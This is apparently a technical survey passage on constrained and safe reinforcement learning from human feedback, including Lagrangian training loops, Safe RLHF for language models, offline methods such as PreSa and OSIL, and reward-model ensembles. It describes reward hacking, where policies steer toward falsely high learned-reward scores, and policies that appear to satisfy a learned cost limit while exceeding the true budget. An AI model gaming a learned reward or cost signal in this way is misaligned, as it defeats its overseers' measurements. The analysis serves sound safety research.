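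Unlike the robot experiments with RLSF and PbCRL, these experiments used real human answers. In a simulated car race, 500 queries with reasons took about 66 minutes, compared with 62 for preferences that allowed ties. With reasons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass. It slowed down for corners and earned a lower return. Each comparison is based on ten test drives.

In a version with potholes and other cars, the weights worked as priorities. When the labels for potholes and collisions dropped from 1 to 0.98, the agent almost never touched the grass but hit more potholes and other cars. The hazards were not independent, however, since with a much lower weight on collisions, other cars also knocked the agent into potholes more often.

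A second person labelled the same 600 pairs. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs with two safe clips. Some of that agreement comes from skipping ambiguous clips, and two people are a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that people agree far more about what is dangerous than about what is good driving, which supports asking about safety separately.

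The method depends heavily on that agreement. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. The method still worked to some extent when up to 10% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong, but it failed above 15%.

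## Enforcing a learned safety limit while training the policy

A cost model only scores behaviour, so training must use those scores to change the policy. Most methods do this with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost.

### The Lagrangian loop

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and *d* the budget. The Lagrangian combines them into one quantity,

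$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ, the term λ*d* is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the total of $r - \lambda c$. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward. With a learned reward $\hat r$ and a learned cost $\hat c$, training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories.
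2. Score every step with both models, and average the total cost per trajectory to get an estimate $\hat J_c$.
3. Update the policy to increase the expected total of $\hat r - \lambda \hat c$.
4. Update the multiplier with step size η: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d)\big)$.

PbCRL follows this pattern with a given reward, a learned cost and a limit of 0.

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. At λ = 0.2, an extra unit of cost is worth accepting only if it brings at least 0.2 more reward. The loop raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

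Suppose a robot has a fast mode with reward 10 and cost 30, and a slow mode with reward 6 and cost 10. The budget is 20. The best policy picks each mode in half of its episodes, for an average reward of 8 and an average cost of exactly 20. The two modes score equally at λ = 0.2, so this is the right penalty weight.

But the loop may never settle there. Suppose η = 0.05, λ starts at 0, and the policy always switches to whichever mode is better at the current λ. The fast mode is better at first, but it is 10 over budget, so λ rises to 0.5. The slow mode is then better, and it is 10 under budget, so λ falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. The average over all updates is optimal, but half of the individual policies are far over budget, and training may stop on one of them.

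Neural-network policies change gradually, so their swings are usually gentler. Still, Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) lists unstable oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common faults of Lagrangian methods. Some error remains even when the costs are correct. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the oracle baseline finished the Goal task with an average cost of 20.7 against a budget of 20.

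### When the cost model is wrong

Errors in the cost model can be much larger, and the loop cannot correct them. Suppose the budget is 20 and the policy's true expected cost is 27, but the cost model estimates it at 19. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier changes by

$$0.05 \times (19 - 20) = -0.05, \qquad \text{when it should change by} \qquad 0.05 \times (27 - 20) = +0.35.$$

The training log shows a cost of 19 against a limit of 20, so the policy appears to meet the limit. The weight on cost therefore falls, even though the policy is actually 35% over the limit.

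More training makes this worse, because the policy takes more risk as λ falls, until the estimated cost reaches 20 or λ reaches zero. If the model still underestimates the cost by 8 when its estimate reaches 20, the true cost is 28. The gap could also widen, because the policy update favours behaviour with a low estimated cost, even when the estimate is wrong. An overestimate instead raises λ unnecessarily.

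Something similar happened in the Goal task, where the plain Bradley–Terry baseline's policy had an average true cost of 26.97 against a budget of 20. Li and colleagues conclude from the steady costs late in training that the policy satisfied its learned constraint. Its return was 24.3, slightly above the oracle's 23.5, so anyone looking only at return and estimated cost would have preferred the unsafe policy.

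Only evidence from outside the loop can reveal the error. PbCRL collects some by requesting new labels on the current policy's trajectories. When Li and colleagues skipped this stage and kept the pre-trained cost model fixed, the true cost on Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, which is over budget. On Push, where the budget is 35, it rose from 34.9 to 37.5.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of this loop with learned models is in language-model training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats an answer's helpfulness as its reward and its harmfulness as its cost. Asking labellers only which answer is better mixes the two. For example, a clear explanation of how to break into a car is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a labeller who has to give one verdict must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

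Safe RLHF therefore asks labellers to compare the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how the harmlessness comparisons and the harm labels together train the cost model. The harm labels set the cost model's zero point, as the safety labels later did in PbCRL.

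*BeaverTails*, a dataset paper from earlier in 2023, gives some support for separating the questions. It found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether labellers had marked an answer as safe.

The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Another penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. Dai and colleagues ran the process for three rounds. From the second round on, people also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which added data on cases that ordinary prompts might miss.

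Practical versions of the loop differ a little from the four steps above. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k\,\hat J_C.$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is positive when the policy is over the limit. The multiplier can shrink but never reaches zero, so cost always has some weight in the objective. The method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a rising multiplier shifts weight from reward to cost without making the updates ever larger. At λ = 3, for example, reward has a weight of 1/4 and cost has a weight of 3/4.

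*Safe RLHF-V* estimates $\hat J_C$ from a moving average of the cost model's output, so it is open to the error in the worked example. Evaluation can have the same problem. *BeaverTails* reported that training lowered the cost of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but it measured that cost with a learned cost model. The result shows that training lowered its target score, which is weaker evidence that the answers became less harmful.

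Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also object that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. They replace the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This addresses the risk that a sample of answers happens to look safer than the model is, but even a larger sample does not help if the cost scores themselves are too low.

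### PbCRL's convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, PbCRL training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. No small change can improve such a policy without breaking the constraint, but a much better policy may still exist.

The proof relies on the cost model learning fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. At update *t*, step sizes of $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-1}$ would meet its conditions. Each step size becomes negligible relative to the faster ones, so the cost model has in effect settled before the policy moves much, and the policy has settled before the multiplier moves much. The steps also shrink quickly enough for random errors to average out, but slowly enough that training cannot stall before it reaches a solution.

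One assumption in the proof is that the cost model has stable solutions and that training stays near one of them. This may not hold, because PbCRL's total loss has no minimum. The proof also has the cost model changing fastest throughout training, but the algorithm refits it only at intervals, with ordinary policy updates in between.

The larger limitation is that the theorem covers only the learned constraint, $\mathbb{E}[\hat C] \le 0$, and doesn't bound how far it is from the true one. An agent can therefore converge as the theorem guarantees and still exceed the true budget. The proof doesn't depend on the dead zone, so it also applies to the plain Bradley–Terry model, whose policy had a true cost of 27, which is 35% over budget.

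### A method with no fitted reward or cost model

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) avoids this gap by not fitting a reward or cost model. Like the loop above, its primal–dual method alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable), but it uses human answers directly in both updates.

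The method scores harmlessness instead of cost, so the limit is a minimum *b* and a policy is acceptable if its expected harmlessness is at least *b*. Evaluators answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Is this trajectory more helpful than that one?
- Is it more harmless?
- Is this single trajectory harmless enough?

For the third question, Liu and colleagues use the same device as PbCRL, an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit.

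The method turns the answers into numbers with a link function *F*, which gives the probability of a "yes" for each difference in score. In the Bradley–Terry model, *F* is the logistic function. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, had the idea of running it backwards. If a fraction *p* of evaluators prefer one trajectory, the estimated difference in score is

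$$F^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 73 of 100 evaluators find the first trajectory more helpful than the second, its reward is about 1 higher. A trajectory that only 27 of 100 evaluators judge harmless enough misses the safety limit by about 1.

Several people have to judge the same pair for this to work. With only one answer, *p* is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite value, so the method caps the estimate at the largest possible difference. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, that cap is about 10. With 16 evaluators, a vote of 15 to 1 gives an estimate of 2.7, but a unanimous vote gives 10. When the true difference is 3, all 16 choose the better trajectory 46% of the time, so estimates from small panels can be badly wrong.

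Liu and colleagues offer two ways to update the policy. The first, NPGPD-HF, estimates the advantage of every action in every state, which is how much better it is to take that action than to follow the current policy. It starts one trajectory in state *s* with action *a* and another in state *s* with the policy's own choice, and evaluators compare them. The update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big[\hat A_r(s,a) + \lambda \hat A_g(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

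where $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_g$ are the estimated advantages for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third question then supplies the average margin above *b*, and λ falls if the margin is positive and rises if it is negative. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, which rules out learning this way on a physical robot.

The other version, ZPGPD-HF, changes all the policy's parameters slightly in one random direction and runs the old and new policies from the same starting state. The evaluators' comparison indicates whether the objective rises in that direction and how steeply. Each round needs only three questions, however many states and actions there are.

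### What the convergence rates cover

Both versions assume that some policy stays within the harmlessness limit by a positive margin ξ. Under this assumption, called the Slater condition, the correct multiplier λ is at most the reward lost by switching from the best policy to the strictly safe one, divided by ξ. In the example with two speeds, the slow mode loses 2 units of reward and is 10 under budget, so λ is at most 0.2, which is its exact value there. The method uses ξ to set an upper limit on λ, so the designer needs a rough estimate of ξ. If even the safest policy barely meets the harmlessness limit, λ may have to be very large and the guarantees become weak.

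Let *T* be the number of updates, *M* the number of evaluators per question, *H* the trajectory length and *D* the number of state–action pairs. *L* is the steepest slope of the inverse link function. Up to constant factors, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation are each at most the sum of three errors:

| | NPGPD-HF | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | 2*D* + 1 | 3 |
| Error from limited updates | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $D/T^{1/4}$ |
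| Error from limited evaluators | $L\sqrt{\log M/M}$ | $D^{3/2}(\log M/M)^{1/4}$ |
| Error from cutting trajectories short | $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ | $D^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)}$ |

For ZPGPD-HF, the theorem prints a square root in the evaluator term for reward, but the proof gives the fourth root shown here.

These rates are global because they compare the result with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, whereas PbCRL's theorem guarantees only a local optimum. Liu and colleagues can prove a stronger result because their policies have a separate parameter for every action in every state, which is possible in small problems but not for a robot with camera input. Their limit also comes directly from the evaluators' judgements, without a fitted cost model.

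The rates apply to the average of all *T* policies. As in the example of the robot with two speeds, that average can be within budget even when many of the individual policies are not. A designer can get the guaranteed performance by picking one of the *T* policies at random for each episode, but the guarantee does not cover deploying only the last one.

### If the link function is wrong

The method works with many link functions, and the three questions can use different ones. Each function must be increasing and give a probability of one half when the scores are equal. But the algorithm has to invert these functions, so the designer must know exactly how score differences determine the probability of each human answer.

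If evaluators are noisier than expected in a way that halves every estimate, the mistake is harmless, because the average safety margin keeps its sign and the policy updates only become smaller. A mistake about the shape of the function, however, can do real damage.

Suppose evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, but the designer estimates margins by inverting the plain logistic function. Every trajectory then gets at least 5% "harmless enough" answers, so no estimated margin can be below −2.9. If 90% of runs have a true margin of +0.5 and 10% have a margin of −9, the true average is −0.45 and the policy violates the limit. Even with unlimited evaluators, the method estimates the margins as +0.45 and −2.9, which average +0.11. The method therefore lowers λ when it should raise it, the same failure as in the worked example with a cost model.

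A link function that included the random answers would fix this, if the designer knew how often they occur. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) studies preference-based learning with an unknown link function. A majority vote can show which of two trajectories is better without a link function. Enforcing a limit on average harmlessness is harder, because the average depends on how bad the bad runs are, and a majority vote doesn't show that.

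### How many human answers the bounds imply

Liu and colleagues show that NPGPD-HF reaches an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the number of evaluators per question grows like $T\log T$. They test it on a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, so each round has 81 questions. Setting every constant factor to 1 and using one round per update gives a rough idea of the total:

| Target error | Updates | Evaluators per question | Total answers |
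|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 460 | 3.7 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 92,000 | 75 billion |

Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons. Reducing the error tenfold requires about 20,000 times as many answers. ZPGPD-HF needs fewer answers per round but far more rounds. Under the same simplification, it takes about 26 billion updates to reduce the error from limited updates alone to 0.1.

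Setting the constants to 1 also hides the size of *L*, which bounds the slope of the inverse logistic function. Near 0 and 1, a tiny change in the share of votes produces a large change in score. With a discount factor of 0.9 and scores between 0 and 1 per step, *L* is about 22,000, and the required number of evaluators grows roughly with *L* squared. At a discount factor of 0.99, *L* exceeds $10^{43}$, which makes the bound useless in practice.

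These are worst-case bounds, and the method needed much less in the test. With NPGPD-HF, 64 evaluators per question did nearly as well as 256, and the constraint violation was about the same even with 16. ZPGPD-HF converged much more slowly and did much worse with 16. But 64 evaluators answering 81 questions still produce 5,184 answers per round, on a problem with only ten states. A program generated all the answers using the same logistic function that the algorithm inverted, so the test does not show what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong link function.

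## Learning safe policies directly from a fixed dataset

The methods described so far improve a policy by running it. A designer cannot do this with only recordings, such as driving logs, and no safe way to test a half-trained policy. Learning from a fixed set of recordings is called offline reinforcement learning.

### Why skip the reward and cost models

The obvious approach is to fit a reward model and a cost model to labels on the recordings, then run a constrained algorithm on both, as Safe RLHF does for language models. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) argues that this suits language models better than robots. The cost model scores a language model's answer once, but a robot may act 1,000 times in an episode, and the errors add up. If the cost model scores every step 0.01 too low, the episode total is too low by 10, which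 is half of a budget of 20.

RLSF relies on new feedback on the policy's own trajectories to correct a learned cost that is too low. Offline training also rules out this correction because the policy takes no actions during training, so the error can remain until deployment.

Gong and colleagues therefore train the policy directly on the labels, with a method called PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment). The argument is plausible, but they do not test it in isolation. Their main baseline with reward and cost models also uses a different kind of policy and a different training algorithm, which may explain its worse safety record. Small errors in a policy can also add up over 1,000 steps.

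### Scoring a segment by the policy's own probabilities

PreSa's dataset consists of pairs of segments. For each pair, a labeller picks the segment that does the task better and marks each segment as safe or unsafe.

The preference half comes from contrastive preference learning (CPL), which Gong and colleagues credit to Hejna and colleagues (2024). CPL replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage $A^*(s,a)$, measured here against the best policy. It also uses a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in PreSa is a copy of the behaviour in the recordings. If training penalises departures from the reference policy with strength κ, the best policy satisfies

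$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\kappa}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \kappa \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The advantage is now a function of the policy's probabilities, so the policy can replace the reward model. It scores a segment by summing κ (written α by Gong and colleagues) times the log-ratio over the steps, and training fits these scores to the recorded preferences with the usual cross-entropy loss.

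For example, take κ = 0.2 and segments of 64 steps. Suppose the policy makes every action in the preferred segment 10% more likely than the reference policy does, and every action in the other segment 10% less likely. The gap in score is 0.2 × 64 × (ln 1.1 − ln 0.9) = 2.6, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.93. With segments of 10 steps, the same policy would give a probability of 0.60.

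Robot actions are continuous, and PreSa's policies add a fixed amount of noise to one chosen action. The implementation therefore uses the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action as the log-probability. The score then measures how much closer the policy's actions are to the recorded actions than the reference policy's are.

### From safety labels to a constraint

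PreSa computes a second score of the same form for safety, with its own strength β:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Let *z* be the average of this score over all the segments, and let *y* be +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. PreSa treats

$$p(\sigma) = S\big(y\,(\psi(\sigma) - z)\big)$$

as the probability of classifying the segment correctly, where *S* is the logistic function. The safety loss is the average of $w\,(1 - p(\sigma))$, with one weight *w* for safe segments and another for unsafe ones. Lowering it makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely.

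Gong and colleagues adapt this loss from work on language models that draws on prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The reference point here is *z*. Removing it raises the average normalised cost (the cost divided by the budget, so values up to 1 are safe) from 0.81 to 1.93 on the eight robot tasks of BulletGym, a simulated test suite. The weights matter even more, because the numbers of safe and unsafe segments can be very uneven. With a budget of 20, the BallRun task has 5,194 safe segments and 14,806 unsafe ones. Removing the weights raised the average cost on four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72.

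The next step turns the loss into a constraint. Gong and colleagues first define a policy as acceptable if $p(\sigma) \ge \delta$ for every segment, where δ sets how strict the constraint is. (It has nothing to do with PbCRL's dead zone.) The problem that PreSa solves, however, only constrains the average:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[p(\sigma)\big] \ge \delta,$$

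where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment of each pair. A Lagrange multiplier λ joins the two parts, and the class weights return:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[w\,(\delta - p(\sigma))\big].$$

Everything in this expression comes from the dataset, so training needs no new trajectories.

The two parts can conflict, since labellers may prefer an unsafe segment because it does the task well. Gong and colleagues tried removing the pairs in which the preferred segment was unsafe. The average reward on BulletGym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They conclude that preferences between unsafe segments carry useful information about the task. But on BallRun, with a budget of 20, the filter removes at least 48% of the pairs, so the worse results may partly come from having less data.

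### The effect of the strictness parameter

Gong and colleagues varied δ from 0.55 to 0.95. In the table, reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return used for normalisation and 1 is the highest.

| | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.65 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.85 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun: cost | 1.94 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| BallRun: reward | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| DroneCircle: cost | 2.21 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
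| DroneCircle: reward | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Eight-task average: cost | 2.54 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 0.81 |
| Eight-task average: reward | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

A higher δ makes the policies safer but lowers their reward. On BallRun, reward falls by almost half, mostly between δ = 0.55 and δ = 0.65, where the policy first comes within budget. On DroneCircle, reward falls by only a tenth, but the policy is not safe until δ reaches 0.95.

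Gong and colleagues conclude that δ effectively controls the level of safety. Raising δ tends to lower the cost, but a designer could not use it to hit a particular budget. On DroneRun, the cost stays between 2.6 and 3.1 for every δ up to 0.85, then drops to 0.33 at 0.95. On AntCircle, the cost is still 3.78 at δ = 0.95, nearly four times the budget.

PreSa is also sensitive to its other settings. On BulletGym, every alternative value that Gong and colleagues tried for κ, β and the balance between the class weights gave an average cost above 1, ranging from 1.19 to 2.83. They describe PreSa as robust to κ and β, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. As with PbCRL's dead zone, identifying the safe settings requires the true cost, which a designer with only labelled recordings does not have.

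The number of labels is less of a problem. The average cost was 0.81 with 10,000 pairs and 0.84 with 2,000, but 2.01 with 100.

### What correct classification leaves open

The constraint is considerably weaker when it applies to the average over segments instead of to every segment. With PreSa's weights for BulletGym, a policy could get about 800 of BallRun's 14,806 unsafe segments completely wrong, including the worst accidents in the dataset, and still satisfy δ = 0.95, provided it classified all the others with certainty.

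Even the stricter version would not bound the policy's expected cost. Suppose the reference policy takes a risky action 50% of the time and a cautious one 1% of the time at some junction, and the dataset contains one single-step segment of each. Training lowers the risky action to 20% and raises the cautious one to 5%. With β = 1, the scores are ln 0.4 = −0.92 and ln 5 = 1.61, and their average is 0.35. Each score is 1.26 from the average on the correct side, so *p* is 0.78 for both segments. The policy therefore satisfies δ = 0.75 on every segment while still taking the risky action 20% of the time.

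The score measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and a policy can move a long way and still be dangerous. A lemma by Gong and colleagues equates a segment's score with its log-probability under the policy, up to constants, which seems to rule this out. However, one of those constants is the segment's log-probability under the reference policy. It stays fixed during training but differs between segments, and this difference causes the problem at the junction.

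The squared distance also ignores direction. If a labeller marks a recording of a car passing a cyclist at 50 cm as unsafe, passing at 30 cm lowers the score as much as passing at 70 cm. Safe recordings of the same situation, if the dataset has any, would move the policy towards leaving more room.

Gong and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound. Let $\hat F$ be the average of *p* over the *N* labelled segments and *F* its average over new segments from the same source. With probability at least 1 − ε, for all policies at once,

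$$|F - \hat F| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

With 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.01. The first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the available policies could fit random labels, and Gong and colleagues give no estimate of it. The bound also assumes that segments are independent, but segments from the same trajectory are not.

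They conclude that a policy that is safe by this measure on the dataset will very probably remain safe when deployed. This doesn't follow, however small the two terms are, because the "same source" is whoever made the recordings, while a deployed policy creates its own sequence of states. A car that drifts slightly from the recorded lane soon reaches positions that appear in no labelled segment, and the bound doesn't cover what it does there.

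### Learning from examples of what to avoid

PreSa needs labels on every segment it trains on. A company may instead have a small collection of runs known to be unsafe, such as recordings of cars running red lights, and a much larger collection that nobody has reviewed. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from such data. The unsafe runs, which the paper calls non-preferred, still do the task well. The unreviewed runs also do the task well but vary in safety. OSIL uses a cost model but needs no reward model.

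OSIL fits its cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating every non-preferred trajectory as having a higher cost than every unlabeled one. This is false for some pairs because the unlabeled set also contains unsafe trajectories. But it holds on average, and Burnwal and colleagues saw no harm from it. The policy then learns to imitate the unlabeled trajectories, with a penalty on the long-term cost the model predicts.

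OSIL uses imitation in place of reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's return can fall below that of the recorded behaviour, and this limit depends on the largest difference between the policy and that behaviour in any state. In practice, OSIL minimises the average difference instead, which is a good substitute only if the recordings cover the relevant states well. The argument also requires recordings with high returns, a requirement that Burnwal and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

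OSIL starts from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a cost budget, but its final loss does not include the budget. The penalty weight rises when the policy's first action has a higher estimated cost than the recorded action, and falls when the estimate is lower. Training therefore pushes the policy's cost down relative to the recorded data, but never checks whether it is within the budget.

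Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, had earlier tackled a similar problem by comparing groups of trajectories, which they call bags. SafeMIL draws one bag of *K* non-preferred trajectories and another of *K* unmarked ones, and trains the cost model to give the first a higher average. If a share *q* of the unmarked trajectories are safe, the second bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

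$$1 - (1-q)^K.$$

With *q* = 0.1, this probability is 57% for bags of 8 and 99.9% for bags of 64. Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the non-preferred bag has the higher average cost with the same probability, assuming that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. Without that assumption, one safe trajectory in the unmarked bag does not guarantee that its average cost is lower. For example, four unmarked trajectories with costs of 0, 60, 60 and 60 average 45, which is higher than the average of four non-preferred trajectories with costs of 30 each. Larger bags still help because averages of larger samples vary less.

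SafeMIL then imitates the unmarked trajectories, giving less weight to those with a higher learned cost. It was clearly safer than competing methods on three tasks where a simulated robot must obey a speed limit. Results were mixed on three navigation tasks, and a simpler preference-based method kept closer to the limit on one of them. The test also somewhat favored SafeMIL, because Burnwal and colleagues filled the unmarked set with trajectories from the top and bottom quarters by cost, so each one was clearly unsafe or clearly safe. OSIL allows for trajectories between these extremes, and its policies were nearly as safe as an agent trained on the true rewards and costs. On one navigation task, OSIL's performance declined gradually as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5.

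### Certifying the training data

OSIL and SafeMIL offer no guarantee about the true budget. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give a guarantee about something easier to check, which is the data the policy learns from. Their method has five steps:

1. A labeller compares short clips and picks the safer one. A Bradley–Terry model of these choices learns a safety value for every state.
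2. The method averages this value over each recorded trajectory and ranks the trajectories.
3. The labeller judges whether each of 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the dataset, went over budget.
4. A statistical test uses these 200 answers to decide how far down the ranking the selection may go.
5. A policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories.

The test begins with the top 15% of the ranking and checks whether the data rule out an unsafe share above 25%. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 trajectories and 30 of the 200 labelled ones are in the top 150. If 38 of the 150 were unsafe, just over the limit, the chance of finding 4 or fewer unsafe ones among the 30 would be 7%, and the chance of finding 5 or fewer would be 16%. With a permitted error of 10%, the selection therefore passes if at most 4 of the 30 are unsafe. If it passes, the test moves on to larger selections and stops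 at the first failure. If the top 15% fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

Haroon and Fleming select whole trajectories because safe behaviour often depends on a sequence of actions. In their example, a corridor offers a safe and a risky action at every step. An expert who always acts safely produced 20% of the recordings, and in the rest each action has a 70% chance of being safe. Overall, 76% of the actions at each step are safe, so a policy that imitates each step separately has only a 6% chance of getting through ten steps without a risky action. Weighting safe actions 20 times as heavily raises the chance of a safe action to 98.4% per step, but the policy will still almost surely take a risky action within 1,000 steps. A policy that imitates only the recordings without a risky action is always safe.

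In SafeMIL's experiments, weighting steps and weighting trajectories worked about equally well on one speed-limit task, Swimmer, and one navigation task, Point-Goal1. Haroon and Fleming also trained step-weighted policies that stayed within budget on those two tasks, but none of their step-weighted policies did so on two harder navigation tasks.

### What the certificate covers

With the settings above, the guarantee is

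$$\Pr\big[\text{the method issues a certificate and more than 25\% of the selection is unsafe}\big] \le 10\%.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the 200 trajectories, for one run on one dataset. It holds even if the safety value is inaccurate, because a poor ranking only makes certificates rarer.

The guarantee limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the training set, but it does not bound the policy's cost. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well inside the target, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. (Haroon and Fleming describe this selection as certified in their text, but not in their results table.) Even a policy that imitated only the Swimmer trajectories truly within budget had an average cost of 37. The certificate also counts all unsafe trajectories equally, so with a budget of 25, a run with a cost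 of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 500.

The 10% limits how often the method issues a false certificate, but the share of issued certificates that are false can be much higher. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. Dividing 10% by the chance of getting a certificate gives an upper limit on the share that are false. Haroon and Fleming's formula puts this chance at about 65% on Point-Goal1 and 23% on HalfCheetah, so up to 15% and 43% of the certificates there, respectively, could be false. They recommend reporting the estimated chance along with the certificate, which seems essential.

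The method issued certificates on 4 of 15 tasks. Its policies met the budget on 12, including those trained on uncertified selections. Imitating only the trajectories that were actually within budget also met it on 12, but that requires a label on every trajectory. CPL, trained on the same safer-than comparisons, met the budget on only 4. CPL's result is a reason for caution about learning policies directly from comparisons, but Haroon and Fleming did not test PreSa, which adds safety labels and a constraint.

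The comparisons contribute less than one might expect, since a classifier trained only on the 200 yes-or-no labels produced policies within budget on 11 tasks. The comparisons mainly help by leaving all 200 labels free for checking the selection.

A certified selection can also help other algorithms. The Constrained Decision Transformer, an offline method that uses the true reward and cost of every step, exceeded the budget on the two certified navigation tasks when trained on all the data. When retrained on selections from the four certified tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. When Haroon and Fleming relaxed the target to 40% unsafe, the transformer exceeded the budget again on at least one selection for every navigation task.

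As in most of these experiments, the labels came from the benchmark's true cost function rather than human labellers. Haroon and Fleming also ran the trained policies and estimated a 22% chance that an episode exceeds its budget, compared with 63% for imitating every recording. Running the policies tests their safety directly, but doing so may be unsafe.

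## Measuring and using uncertainty in the learned reward

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can end up in situations that no label covers. The reward model still scores every action there, with no sign that these scores are guesses. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards high scores, and some scores are high only by mistake, which researchers call reward hacking. A method that also measures how reliable each score is can avoid the guesses, or ask people to check them if they are still giving labels.

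### Ensembles

The usual way to measure reliability is to train several reward models separately and see where they disagree. Suppose five models score two options:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Option B | 9, 9, 9, 9, −6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

B has the higher mean, 6 to 5, but A is higher on the mean minus one standard deviation, 5 to 0, and on the lowest score. Pessimism means scoring an option below its average estimate because the estimate is uncertain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, using a similar case in which one action has a slightly higher estimate but much more uncertainty. An agent that picks the highest of many estimates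 will also tend to pick overestimates.

Preference comparisons do not give the reward models a common zero point, so differences between their raw scores do not reliably measure disagreement. A rule that takes the lowest score would just select the model with the lowest zero point. Rescaling each model's scores to the same mean largely fixes this.

An ensemble can help even without a penalty. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new agents on finished reward models in a small control task. Single networks gave falsely high scores to some states outside their training data, which could lead the new agents to those states. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward model. The networks tend to overrate different states, so averaging reduces these errors.

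### Errors that all the models share

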